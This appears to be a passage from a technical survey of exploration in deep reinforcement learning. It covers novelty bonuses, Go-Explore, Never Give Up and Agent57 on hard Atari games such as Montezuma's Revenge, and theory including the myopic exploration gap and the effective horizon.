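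The experiments compared PPO plus the new bonus with plain PPO, random network distillation and two other bonuses, with 32 runs of each. The tasks were simple control problems, simulated robots with rare rewards, mazes, and MinAtar, a set of miniature versions of Atari games. The new bonus did better than plain PPO and about as well as random network distillation, and it did best of all the methods in the miniature Breakout. The two bonuses that had to learn their own description of the state excelled in some tasks and failed in others. All methods used common default settings, which is a fair test of how they work untuned but may understate what the more complicated ones can do.

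Diaz-Bone and colleagues go further and address why uncertainty estimates in deep networks have been unreliable. They combine a fixed random function with a trained network that learns to cancel it in states the agent has visited, so the remainder is close to zero in familiar states and large elsewhere. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, passes this remainder back through time with a Bellman-style target, as the uncertainty Bellman equation does with variance. One policy learns to maximize reward, while a second, which chooses all the actions during training, maximizes reward plus this measure of novelty. The exploring policy gradually lost its ability to learn as its goal kept changing, so they regularly move its weights part of the way back toward random values.

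One study compared DEVOTE with four alternatives built on the same SAC agent, using five runs each, and measured how much of the space each agent reached in three environments without rewards. DEVOTE covered the most in a spiral maze and with a simulated running robot, and matched the best in Deep Sea. Plain SAC, which explores through the randomness of its policy, covered little in all three. Random network distillation helped in Deep Sea and with the robot but failed in the maze, while Thompson sampling helped only in the maze.

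The other two tasks had rewards, and DEVOTE earned the most in both. In one, a four-legged robot gets a reward for moving toward a goal, but a wall blocks the direct path. In the other, a robot arm gets a reward for lifting an object but no hint about where to put it. Both tasks therefore have a small reward that leads to a dead end, whereas Osband and colleagues believed that small rewards in Atari lead the right way. Their explanation predicts DEVOTE's large gains over plain SAC in these two tasks, but the results do not imply similar gains in games where the points lead the right way.

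None of the three proposals has results on full Atari games. The agents of Diaz-Bone and colleagues observed at most 31 numbers, apart from the grid in Deep Sea. They leave images to future work, and Radji and Maillard do the same for large images. Both methods rely on random features that compare states by the distance between them, but two Atari screens can be close pixel by pixel and differ in the position of the ball. The uncertainty method of 2017 avoided this problem by using features that DQN had learned for playing the game. It is not yet known whether the newer methods can use learned features without becoming as sensitive to the task as the bonuses that Taïga and colleagues tested.

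## Games where random exploration fails, and the systems that solved them

DQN and MuZero both scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, and its first room shows why.

### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

The player controls an explorer in an underground pyramid. The first reward is for picking up a key. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, divide the route to it into five steps:

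1. climb down a ladder
2. get down a rope
3. climb down a second ladder
4. jump over a moving skull
5. climb up a third ladder to the key

The player earns nothing before reaching the key, and loses a life after a bad fall or contact with the skull. Q-learning therefore has no reward to learn from until the agent completes the whole route by chance. The probability of that is the product of the probabilities of completing each of the five steps. If a random player managed each step one time in ten, it would get the key about once in 100,000 attempts.

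Salimans and Chen report that uniformly random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. If a step is one decision, that is more than nine hours of play. DQN's early, mostly random phase lasts a million decisions, so DQN would probably find the key once or twice at most in that time, too rarely to learn much from it.

After reaching the key in Montezuma's Revenge, the player must carry it back to one of two doors to leave the first room, which is one of 24 in the first level. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent leaves this room once every few million steps, and that later rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

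These chances are small but not zero, so more experience helps. Burda and colleagues trained PPO without any exploration bonus for 1.97 billion frames, ten times as many as DQN had. It averaged 2,497 points, about half the human average of 4,753.

### The other hard-exploration games

In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues sorted the Atari games by whether local exploration, such as epsilon-greedy, is enough for a high score. They classed seven games as hard to explore, with rare rewards: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. They also listed ten games that are hard to explore despite frequent rewards, including Ms. Pac-Man and Q\*bert.

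In Pitfall, the player runs through a jungle looking for treasures that are far apart, and loses points by running into obstacles. Random play scores −229 and a human tester 6,464. An agent that encounters only penalties learns to avoid them, which is why so many agents score almost exactly zero. In Private Eye, a detective collects clues and stolen goods around a town and must return them to the right places. Random play scores 25 and the human tester 69,571.

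The classification was a rough judgment, and Freeway is a doubtful case. The player moves a chicken across a busy road, scores only at the far side, and can get there by holding "up". Bellemare and colleagues' own DQN runs averaged about 31 points, as good as a human, while A3C, an agent that learns a policy directly, scored zero. A likely reason is that a DQN agent whose Q-network happens to rank "up" highest will press it many times in a row, whereas an agent whose policy starts out nearly random will not.

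### Pseudo-counts

Exact visit counts are of little use on Atari, so Bellemare and colleagues estimated counts by training a density model, which assigns a probability to any screen based on the screens it has seen. The model works on a grayscale image of 42 by 42 pixels and predicts each pixel from its neighbors, so a new screen that resembles familiar ones gets a fairly high probability.

The estimate depends on how much one more viewing changes the model. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability just after. The *pseudo-count* is

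N = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If ρ rises from 1% to 1.98%, N is 1, as if the agent had seen the screen once in 100 screens. If ρ rises from 50% to 50.495%, N is 50. The agent receives an exploration bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01) on top of the game's reward. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred.

Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus to Double DQN. After 50 million frames, a quarter of the frames used to train DQN, the agent had reached 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, compared with two without the bonus. It averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600.

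Besides adding the bonus, the team mixed the Q-learning target with the agent's actual return over the rest of the episode, so that distant rewards affected the value estimates of early states sooner. Without this mixing, the bonus agent still explored many more rooms, but its value estimates soon became inaccurate and its score collapsed, so an agent may find rewards and still fail to learn from them.

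### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues developed at OpenAI, measures novelty with two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent visits. Its error is low on screens like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so the error serves as the exploration bonus.

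Earlier bonuses rewarded errors in predicting the next screen, which can attract an agent to anything random, such as a television showing static. Burda and colleagues tested such a bonus in an agent otherwise identical to their random network distillation agent, using *sticky actions*, a setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent averaged 400 points and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would cross the boundary. Random network distillation largely avoids this problem because it rewards errors in predicting the outputs of a fixed network, which contain no such randomness.

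The team also counted future bonuses past the end of a game, so that the agent would not avoid a risky but interesting jump just because it might die. They raised the discount factor for game rewards from 0.99 to 0.999, so a reward 300 decisions away counted for 74% of its value instead of 5%. This greatly improved performance.

Both agents in the table trained for 1.97 billion frames with sticky actions:

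| Game | PPO alone | PPO with random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

Random network distillation was the first method to beat the average human on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its exploration bonus made a large difference there and in Venture and Private Eye, but none in Pitfall or Solaris. With 1,024 copies of the game running in parallel instead of 128, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 10,070.

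The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level, which requires opening two final doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each door uses up a key, so the player has to pass up the immediate reward for opening two easier doors. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus handles the consequences of short-term choices but not long-term plans.

### Starting from a human demonstration

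Another approach gives the agent a recorded human game. Most such methods train the agent partly to imitate the player. Salimans and Chen list these methods' scores on Montezuma's Revenge, which range from 4,740 points for an early version of the idea to 41,098 for an agent that learned from YouTube videos.

Their own method uses the recording as a set of starting positions instead of imitating the player's actions, which requires an emulator that can restore a saved state. Training begins near the end of the recording, where the agent needs only a few good actions to match the human's remaining score. Once at least 20% of the parallel games match that score, the starting point moves back a little. In the first room, the agent starts directly in front of the key, then halfway up the last ladder, then before the skull, and so on back to the beginning. At each stage it has to discover only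 a short stretch, because it already knows how to play the rest.

The agent scored 74,500, slightly more than the 71,500 in its single human demonstration, partly by collecting diamonds that the human had missed. It explored only through the ordinary randomness of PPO's policy. But training took about 50 billion frames on 128 GPUs over two weeks. Salimans and Chen did not have the resources to repeat it and see how consistent the result was. They had also recorded the demonstration with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes.

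The agent had partly learned one particular route. With sticky actions its average score fell to 10,000, and when 1% of its actions were random it fell to 8,400. The method also worked much worse on Gravitar and Pitfall.

### Go-Explore

Go-Explore finds its own starting positions, without human help. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced it in *Go-Explore* (2019) and extended it in *First return, then explore* (2021). They argued that exploration-bonus methods have two weaknesses. The bonus for an area fades as the agent collects it, so an agent that leaves a promising area may have no reason to go back. An agent that tries to return keeps exploring on the way, so it often dies before it arrives.

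Go-Explore avoids both problems by remembering where it has been and returning there before it explores. It groups similar screens into *cells* by shrinking each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of gray. For every cell it has reached, an archive stores the emulator's state, the sequence of actions that led there and the score. The first phase repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favoring those it has rarely chosen or visited.
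2. Return to it by restoring the saved emulator state.
3. Explore from there with random actions for 100 steps, repeating the previous action with probability 95% at each step.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the run reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the old entry.

This phase uses no neural network, and nothing in step 3 depends on what the program has learned. Only the choice of where to start is directed. The exploration from there is undirected, although each action lasts about 20 steps on average, which makes it closer to the long random actions of Dabney and colleagues than to epsilon-greedy.

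Suppose again that a random player in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge manages each of the five steps one time in ten. If every attempt starts from the beginning, it needs about 100,000 attempts to get the key. If it can save its progress after every step, it needs about ten attempts for each, or 50 in all. The actual number is higher because the program also uses attempts on cells that lead nowhere, but it no longer multiplies with every additional obstacle.

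Go-Explore's first phase produces high-scoring action sequences that work only if the game unfolds exactly as before. The second phase turns them into a policy that can cope with randomness. It uses Salimans and Chen's method, which starts training near the end of a recorded game and moves the starting point backward, but it replaces the human recording with Go-Explore's own sequences.

Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge with this general-purpose definition of a cell. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by game-specific facts, such as the explorer's position, the room and the keys held, the average rose above 650,000, and the best run scored nearly 18 million. With game-specific knowledge, Go-Explore also averaged almost 60,000 on Pitfall, where earlier learning agents without demonstrations had scored nothing.

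Restoring a saved state is a large advantage that a robot, for example, would not have. The 2021 paper therefore included a version that learns a policy that plays its way back to a chosen cell. That version also did well on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, so the approach does not depend on restoring states, although the first results did.

### Never Give Up

*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) also addressed fading bonuses, but without saved states. Its bonus combines novelty over two time scales.

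*Novelty within the episode* compares the current situation with those the agent has already encountered in the episode. The bonus is roughly 1/√n, where n estimates how many times the agent has been in a similar situation, so the fourth visit earns half as much as the first. This memory is cleared before each new episode, so the agent always has a reason to pass through familiar rooms to reach the unfamiliar ones behind them.

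*Novelty across episodes* multiplies that bonus by a factor between 1 and 5, computed with random network distillation. The factor is larger for situations that are rare across all of training and falls to 1 as they become familiar, so the total bonus never disappears.

To identify similar situations, the system uses a network trained to predict which action the agent took between two successive screens. This training leads the network to represent what the agent can influence and leave out the rest. Otherwise, every moment would look new to an agent standing still on a city street, because pedestrians keep passing.

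A permanent bonus could distract the agent from the game. One network therefore learns a family of policies, each of which maximizes

game reward + β × bonus

for a different β. The policy with β = 0 cares only about the score, while the others explore to different degrees. Because Q-learning is off-policy, the score-seeking policy can learn from what the exploring ones find.

The Never Give Up agent was built on R2D2 and played 256 copies of a game at once, over tens of billions of frames. It averaged 8,400 on Pitfall, above the human baseline of 6,464, and was the first agent to score above zero on that game without demonstrations or hand-made features. Its median human-normalized score over all 57 Atari games was 1,344%.

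### Agent57 and the human benchmark

Never Give Up trained all its policies in the same proportions on every game, whether or not the game needed exploration. *Agent57* (2020), by many of the same researchers, added a controller that chooses a policy for each episode. The controller favors policies that have recently scored well but occasionally tries the others, so the agent can explore heavily in one game and hardly at all in another. It also chooses how far ahead each policy looks, with discount factors up to 0.9999. Agent57 estimates game rewards and exploration bonuses with separate networks, which makes learning more stable.

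Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. It averaged about 9,400 on Montezuma's Revenge, 18,800 on Pitfall and 79,700 on Private Eye. Training lasted 90 billion frames, 450 times as long as DQN's.

Agent57's closest result was in Skiing, where it scored −4,203 against the human's −4,337 and random play's −17,098, a human-normalized score of 101%. Skiing is hard because the penalties for missed gates come only at the end of the run, so the agent has to work out which of many earlier actions caused them. Bellemare and colleagues had classed the game as easy to explore, so better exploration alone would not have been enough to beat the benchmark on every game.

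MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in about 390 million frames, where Agent57 had needed nearly 80 billion. It kept Agent57's family of policies and the controller that chooses among them, but changed how the agent learns, with more stable targets, rescaled errors, a deeper network, and a smoothed version of the policy for choosing actions. In Alien, Agent57 scored 3,094 points after a billion frames, while MEME scored 41,049 after 200 million. Agent57 did reach 252,890 with its full 90 billion frames. Agent57 therefore needed most of its frames because it learned slowly, not because it had to search for rewards.

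### Results since 2025

Simple exploration still fails on some of these games, even in otherwise very strong agents. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) added a memory of the last 160 observations to Beyond the Rainbow, the desktop agent that explores through noisy networks. The table shows average scores after 200 million frames with sticky actions, for agents that all lack a novelty bonus.

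| Game | Human | DQN | Beyond the Rainbow | Beyond the Rainbow with memory | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30 | 26 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 209 | 3,618 | 3,898 | 12,570 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 13 | 1 | 1,818 | 0 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 1,478 | 853 | 5,822 | 5,851 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 1,113 | 100 | 154 | 26,432 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,852 |
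| Pitfall | 6,464 | −45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with memory had a median human-normalized score of 613% across the benchmark but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. It still beat the human in three of the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had singled out. In Venture, adding memory raised the score from 1 to 1,818 with the same exploration rule, so a low score in a "hard-exploration" game can have causes other than poor exploration. MEME, which uses novelty bonuses, scored 2,890 on Montezuma's Revenge after the same number of frames, according to Clark and colleagues, and needs more experience to pass the human there.

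*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) modifies random network distillation so that its bonus behaves more like a visit count. In the original method, two screens that the agent has visited equally often can earn very different bonuses. The new method adds random noise to the predictor's targets. After n visits to a screen, the predictor has averaged n noisy targets, so its squared error should be about 1/n of the noise's variance on any screen.

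Fang and colleagues' exploration bonus averaged 8,239 on Montezuma's Revenge, against 5,494 for random network distillation in the same experiments. Burda and colleagues had reported 8,152 for random network distillation in 2018. Plain PPO also scored lower in the newer experiments, with zero compared to 2,497 in the 2018 ones. The new bonus may well be better under equal conditions, but its score is about the same as the 2018 result.

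### Were the methods tuned to a few famous games?

Critics object that researchers designed these methods for Montezuma's Revenge and a handful of similar games, and there is good evidence for this. Taïga and colleagues found that bonuses help little on the rest of the benchmark, and earlier results from Bellemare and colleagues had pointed the same way. When Bellemare and colleagues added pseudo-counts to A3C and ran it on 60 games, the bonus raised the score on Enduro from 0 to 749 but cut the score on Up and Down from 34,363 to 8,706. Plain A3C had the best score in 26 games and the bonus version in 24.

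Scores on Montezuma's Revenge also depend on details unrelated to exploration. In the same experiments, the bonus agent averaged 143 points when losing a life ended the episode and 1,127 when it did not. Burda and colleagues got a very different average when they repeated their best setting with ten runs instead of five. They attributed this mainly to single choices, such as whether an agent goes left or right from the first room, although they had also changed some of the code. Go-Explore's score rose from 43,000 to 650,000 points when it used knowledge specific to the game.

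The objection is weaker against Agent57 and MEME. Each used one design for all 57 games and beat the human baseline on every one, including the ordinary games where a fixed bonus often does harm. The controller probably helps on those games, because it can choose policies that ignore novelty. Both designs may still be fitted to Atari as a whole, because the researchers had access to the entire benchmark while developing them.

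Tests outside Atari are a better check of novelty bonuses. Fang and colleagues ran their bonus on eight simulated robot tasks, changing only the size of the network's output between tasks. It did at least as well as every other method on all eight. In a task where a robot hand has to hammer a nail, it scored 13,221, against 6,522 for random network distillation and 597 for PPO. Novelty bonuses can therefore help in other domains where rewards are rare. Fang and colleagues chose these tasks because their rewards are rare, so the results do not show how the bonus would do on tasks where random actions already find rewards.

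## Theory: why random exploration can fail and why it often works

Worst-case theory predicts that random exploration will fail on almost any long task, but in practice it fails on only a minority of Atari games. To explain the difference, theorists have looked for properties that the easy games share.

### The worst case

Suppose a task has A actions and T decisions, and only one of the A^T possible action sequences earns a reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that a learner may have to try about half of the sequences to have an even chance of finding the best policy. With 18 actions and 10 decisions, there are about 3.6 × 10^12 sequences. At DQN's pace of 15 decisions a second, each sequence lasts two-thirds of a second, and trying half of them would take about 38,000 years.

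Epsilon-greedy does even worse than random play if the agent's current guesses are wrong. With ε = 0.1 and 18 actions, the probability of taking ten specific non-greedy actions in a row is about 3 × 10^−23, ten billion times smaller than under the random policy. But if the greedy policy already gets eight of the ten actions right, the agent needs to find only two by random exploration, and the probability rises to about 1 in 72,000.

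The lower bound applies to every algorithm, including directed ones. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the agent learns nothing about the others by trying one. Directed exploration helps when many sequences lead to the same states. For example, an agent might steer a falling ball left or right at each of 20 rows of pegs, with a prize only in the leftmost slot. There are 2^20 paths, so random play wins about once in a million attempts. But the ball can be in only 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 positions when the agent makes a decision, so a directed agent has far less to explore.

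R-MAX, a directed algorithm, exploits this by assuming that any action it has not yet tried in a state gives the largest possible reward, and by planning the best route under that assumption. Each episode therefore either tries a new action in some state or achieves the best possible return. In a task with S states, A actions and no randomness, R-MAX needs at most S × A episodes, which is 420 for the falling ball.

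### Why these guarantees do not reach neural networks

An Atari game has far too many states for an agent to try every action in each one. A useful guarantee must therefore apply to agents that generalize from the states they have seen, which requires some structure in the functions they learn.

One common measure of that structure is the *eluder dimension*. Roughly, it is the length of the longest list of inputs in which the values of the earlier inputs never determine the value of the next. For a weighted sum of d features, the list has about d entries, because d independent observations determine all the weights. But DQN's units output zero whenever their weighted input is negative, so a single unit can be zero almost everywhere and positive in one small region. Observing a zero provides little information about where that region is. According to the lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement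 Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the eluder dimension is exponential even for one such unit.

*Going Beyond Linear RL* (2021) reports that the measure was known to give useful bounds only for linear functions and monotone functions of them. According to the lecture notes, it can also be too pessimistic, and a different algorithm does better on the single unit. For one-layer networks with d inputs, however, *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that any algorithm can need on the order of (1/η)^(d−2) samples to find an answer within η of the best. For 20 inputs and an error of 0.1, that is 10^18 samples. The proof uses a reward that, as with the single winning sequence, is zero over a large flat region and positive only in an exponentially small one.

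The known algorithms with strong guarantees for general function classes are also hard to run, because they must solve difficult optimization problems or sample from complicated distributions, as Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) note in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. An epsilon-greedy agent only has to fit a function to data, which researchers know how to do with large networks. The exploration bonuses in Atari agents borrow the idea of optimism, but the theorems about optimism do not cover the networks that those agents use.

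### The myopic exploration gap

Dann and colleagues studied when simple exploration is provably efficient. They call methods such as epsilon-greedy and softmax *myopic* because these methods only perturb the current policy. Their efficiency on a task depends on how easily perturbing the current policy reveals a better one.

Suppose the agent's greedy policy is π. Its *myopic exploration gap* α is the largest value, over all other policies π′, of

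(return of π′ − return of π) / √c

The number c measures how poorly the exploring agent covers the policies π and π′. In a task with finitely many states, c is the smallest number, at least 1, such that the agent visits every state-action pair at least 1/c times as often as π and π′ do. For example, if π′ differs from π in two actions, an epsilon-greedy agent makes both changes with probability (ε/A)², so c is about (A/ε)².

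The comparison policy π′ need not be optimal. A slightly better policy close to the current one can give a larger gap than a much better policy far from it. The agent can therefore improve in a series of small steps, each easy to find by chance.

Dann and colleagues prove that their algorithm stops using policies with a gap of at least α after about T²d/α² episodes, where d measures the complexity of the functions it can learn. They also prove that some tasks require about d/α² episodes, so the dependence on α cannot be improved. In the worst case, 1/α² grows as (A/ε)^T, which is the exponential growth described above.

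Their grid-world example makes precise the suggestion by Osband and colleagues that small rewards help when they lead the right way. An agent must travel from start to goal in exactly 13 moves. The three versions of the task have the same map and the same best route, but different rewards:

- *Reward only at the goal.* With four possible moves and ε = 0.1, 1/α² is about 3 × 10^21 for many poor policies.
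- *Small rewards along the route.* With one every two steps, any policy that misses something can improve by changing at most two moves. The value of 1/α² falls to about a million or less.
- *Small rewards leading to the wrong corner.* The agent quickly learns to collect them all. It then faces the same 3 × 10^21 as when there were no small rewards.

Myopic exploration also works well when actions barely affect which state comes next. The agent then sees much the same situations whatever it does, and a single random action is enough to test an alternative.

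The agent's losses also shrink more slowly when it needs longer runs of exploration. If finding an improvement takes h unusual actions in a row, the best bound Dann and colleagues derive for the average loss per episode shrinks as K^(−1/(h+2)) over K episodes. Halving this bound takes 8 times as many episodes when h is 1, and about 33,000 times as many when h is 13.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that these bounds are often vacuous, meaning no better than the worst case. In their counterexample, going left earns one point at each of T steps. Going right earns nothing until the last step, when an agent that has gone right every time receives T − 1 points. Looking one step ahead is enough to solve this task, but the analysis cannot rule out that the algorithm adopts the all-right policy at some stage. The only way to improve on that policy is to change every action, so the bound is about A^T.

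An agent that starts by exploring at random would almost never find the reward for always going right, so this danger is mostly theoretical. The gap is also hard to calculate for a real game. Laidlaw and colleagues left it out of their experiments for both reasons. The gap still explains well why misleading rewards hurt, but it does not predict how long a particular Atari game will take to learn.

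### Acting greedily on the values of random play

To test theories against real benchmarks, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic tasks: 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of generated video games) and 33 small grid worlds. For each task, a program listed every state an agent can reach (tens of millions in some tasks) and the result of every action there. With this table, one can calculate the exact value of any policy, which is impossible for a full game.

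The Q-function of the random policy gives the expected total reward for taking an action now and then playing at random until the end. Surprisingly, an agent that always chooses the action with the highest such value plays perfectly in 104 of the 155 tasks.

A corridor with five squares, numbered 0 to 4, shows how this can happen. The agent earns a reward of 1 on reaching square 0, and a wall blocks the other end. With a discount factor of 0.9, random play is worth 0.71 from square 1, 0.47 from square 2, 0.34 from square 3 and 0.27 from square 4. From square 2, stepping toward the goal is worth 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64, and stepping away is worth 0.9 × 0.34 = 0.30. Random play reaches the goal slowly, but it gets there sooner on average from nearby squares, so choosing the move with the higher value leads toward the goal from every square. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning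 within Trust Horizons* (2024) proves this ordering for a five-state corridor.

The property can fail when a good plan depends on avoiding mistakes that random play often makes, as on the ledge used earlier to illustrate Q-learning. The safe path gives a reward of 5. On the ledge, one action gives a reward of 10 and the other three lead to a fall, with a reward of −100. The average reward for random play on the ledge is therefore (10 − 300)/4 = −72.5, so an agent that relies on these values takes the safe path and misses the reward of 10.

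Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO and DQN for 5 million steps on every task and counted a task as solved if the agent found a perfect policy. Their table compares the property with PPO's results. The DQN column below follows from their results for each task.

| Acting greedily on random play's values | Tasks | PPO solved | DQN solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 104 | 80 (77%) | 85 (82%) |
| Not optimal | 51 | 15 (29%) | 32 (63%) |

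Of the 95 tasks that PPO solved, 80 have the property. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when the property holds and to fail when it does not. This is true of PPO, but DQN, the Atari agent whose success needs explaining, also solved most of the tasks that lack the property. One likely reason is that Q-learning uses the value of the best next action in its targets, so it improves on the values of random play as it learns. Another is that the test was lenient. A single perfect evaluation game was enough, and DQN had many chances to play one because its greedy policy changes constantly during training.

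### Greedy Over Random Policy and the effective horizon

The property suggests a very simple learning algorithm, which Laidlaw and colleagues call Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. It settles the actions of an episode one at a time, from first to last. For each decision, it does the following:

1. It replays the actions it has already settled on.
2. It tries every possible sequence of the next k actions.
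3. After each sequence, it plays at random until the end of the episode. It repeats this m times and averages the total reward.
4. It settles on the first action of the sequence with the best average, and moves to the next decision.

With k = 1, GORP picks the action with the highest estimated value, assuming random play afterwards. A larger k adds exact lookahead. In the ledge example, GORP with k = 1 chooses the safe path. With k = 2, it tries stepping onto the ledge and then taking the good action, which gives a reward of 10 every time, so it chooses the ledge.

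The algorithm uses T² × A^k × m steps in total. Laidlaw and colleagues define the *effective horizon* H so that this total equals T² × A^H:

H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon H combines how many steps ahead GORP must look, k, with how hard it is to tell actions apart through the noise of random play. H is the smallest value of k + log_A m over all k, where A is the number of actions and m is the fewest random games per action sequence that let GORP find the best policy at least half the time. For example, with 18 actions, one step of lookahead and 100 random games per action, H is 1 + log₁₈ 100 ≈ 2.6. An episode of 10 decisions then takes 180,000 steps to solve, compared with 1.8 × 10^13 in the worst case.

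The number of random games needed to identify the best action depends on the gap between its value and that of the next best action. If only one of the A^T action sequences earns a point, the best first action still has the highest value under random play, but only by about 1/A^(T−1). Detecting this gap takes an enormous number of games, so the effective horizon is close to the full horizon T. If instead every correct action earns a point and a wrong one ends all chance of earning more, the gap is at least one point and the effective horizon barely grows with T.

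If the game instead awarded all those points at the end of the episode, the effective horizon would be just as short, because random games run to the end and their total scores would stay the same. Frequent rewards are therefore unnecessary in this theory, as long as a better first action raises the average score of the random play that follows it.

Four of the BRIDGE tasks show where the theory's predictions hold and where they fail. All figures are in steps. The bound for directed exploration is the R-MAX guarantee, S × A × T.

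| Task | Bound for directed exploration | Bound from effective horizon | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, 10 decisions | 984,000 | 3,600 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Freeway, 50 decisions | 5.1 million | 18 million | 329,000 | 40,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, 15 decisions | 2.3 million | 4.2 × 10^12 | failed | failed |
| Pong, 30 decisions | 361,000 | 4.7 billion | 141,000 | 97,000 |

In one Freeway position, random play is expected to score 0.136 points after pressing "up", 0.118 after waiting and 0.116 after pressing "down". The differences are tiny but favor the right action, and a few thousand random games would reveal them, whereas the worst-case bound for this task is about 10^25 steps.

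Montezuma's Revenge also has the property, but it is still hard because random play in the shortened version almost never reaches the reward, which makes the gap between actions tiny. PPO, DQN and GORP all failed to solve it. Directed exploration would need at most 2.3 million steps, because the task has only about 8,500 states. On Seaquest, by contrast, the number of steps that guarantees success for directed exploration is hundreds of times larger than the number PPO or DQN used, because it allows for trying every action in every state.

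The theory is far off in Pong, where GORP needed 84 million steps while PPO and DQN needed fewer than 150,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that once a network learns to hit the ball, it uses that skill in every rally, whereas GORP has to work out each decision separately.

### How well the effective horizon predicts learning

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several theoretical bounds with the number of steps that PPO and DQN needed. Covering length is based on how long random play takes to try every action in every state. The effective planning window is based on looking ahead a fixed number of steps and ignoring later rewards. The rank correlations include only the tasks that the agent solved. "Accuracy" is the share of tasks in which the bound correctly predicted whether the agent would succeed at all.

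| Bound | Rank correlation with PPO | Accuracy for PPO | Rank correlation with DQN | Accuracy for DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 63% | 0.15 | 76% |
| Directed exploration | 0.26 | 67% | 0.31 | 77% |
| Covering length | 0.35 | 72% | 0.27 | 85% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 75% | 0.58 | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 86% | 0.74 | 86% |
| The other deep algorithm's results | 0.77 | 85% | 0.77 | 99% |

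The effective horizon ranked the tasks by difficulty for PPO and DQN about as well as either algorithm's results ranked them for the other. Its bounds were typically within a factor of 31 of the number of steps PPO actually took and within a factor of 67 for DQN, whereas the worst-case bound was off by a factor of more than 10^10.

PPO solved 61% of the tasks and DQN solved 75%, so always predicting success would be that accurate for each algorithm. The effective horizon was a clear improvement for PPO. For DQN it reached 86% accuracy, only one percentage point better than two of the older bounds, so the ranking is stronger evidence for DQN.

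The theory also had some success predicting how changes to a task or an agent affect learning. When PPO started from a policy trained on human play or on other levels, the effective horizon predicted the change in learning time with a rank correlation of 0.57, while covering length had a negative correlation. A good starting policy replaces the random policy in GORP, which shortens the effective horizon.

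Laidlaw and colleagues also added rewards for progress, such as moving closer to the goal, to the grid worlds. Here the correlations were weaker, at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Dann and colleagues had argued that this kind of reward shaping does not change how efficiently epsilon-greedy explores. The two results are compatible because that argument assumes the added rewards cancel out over an episode. In the formula Laidlaw and colleagues used, they do not cancel out, so an episode that ends close to the goal keeps a higher score than one that ends far away.

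### SQIRL: extending the theory to random environments

GORP learns a fixed list of actions, which works only if the same actions always produce the same game. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to tasks with randomness. It added sticky actions to every BRIDGE task, so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the new tasks, acting greedily on the values of random play still achieved at least 95% of the best return.

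The new algorithm, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), replaces GORP's averages with a neural network. To learn a policy for decision number i, it proceeds as follows:

1. It plays m episodes, following the policy it has already learned up to decision i and acting at random afterwards.
2. It trains a network on these episodes to predict the total reward that random play will earn after a given state and action.
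3. If k is larger than 1, it improves these predictions by k − 1 backward steps, using the reward plus the best predicted value in the next state as the target.
4. It fixes the greedy policy for decision i and moves on to the next.

DQN is very hard to analyze because its estimates affect the data it collects, and that data in turn changes its estimates. SQIRL avoids this feedback by collecting every batch of data with a fixed policy followed by random play. The network only has to make accurate predictions for situations like those in its training data, which neural networks do well in practice. The resulting guarantee covers neural networks, unlike the guarantees for directed exploration. Its bound on the number of steps needed is exponential only in a version of the effective horizon and grows in proportion to the network's complexity.

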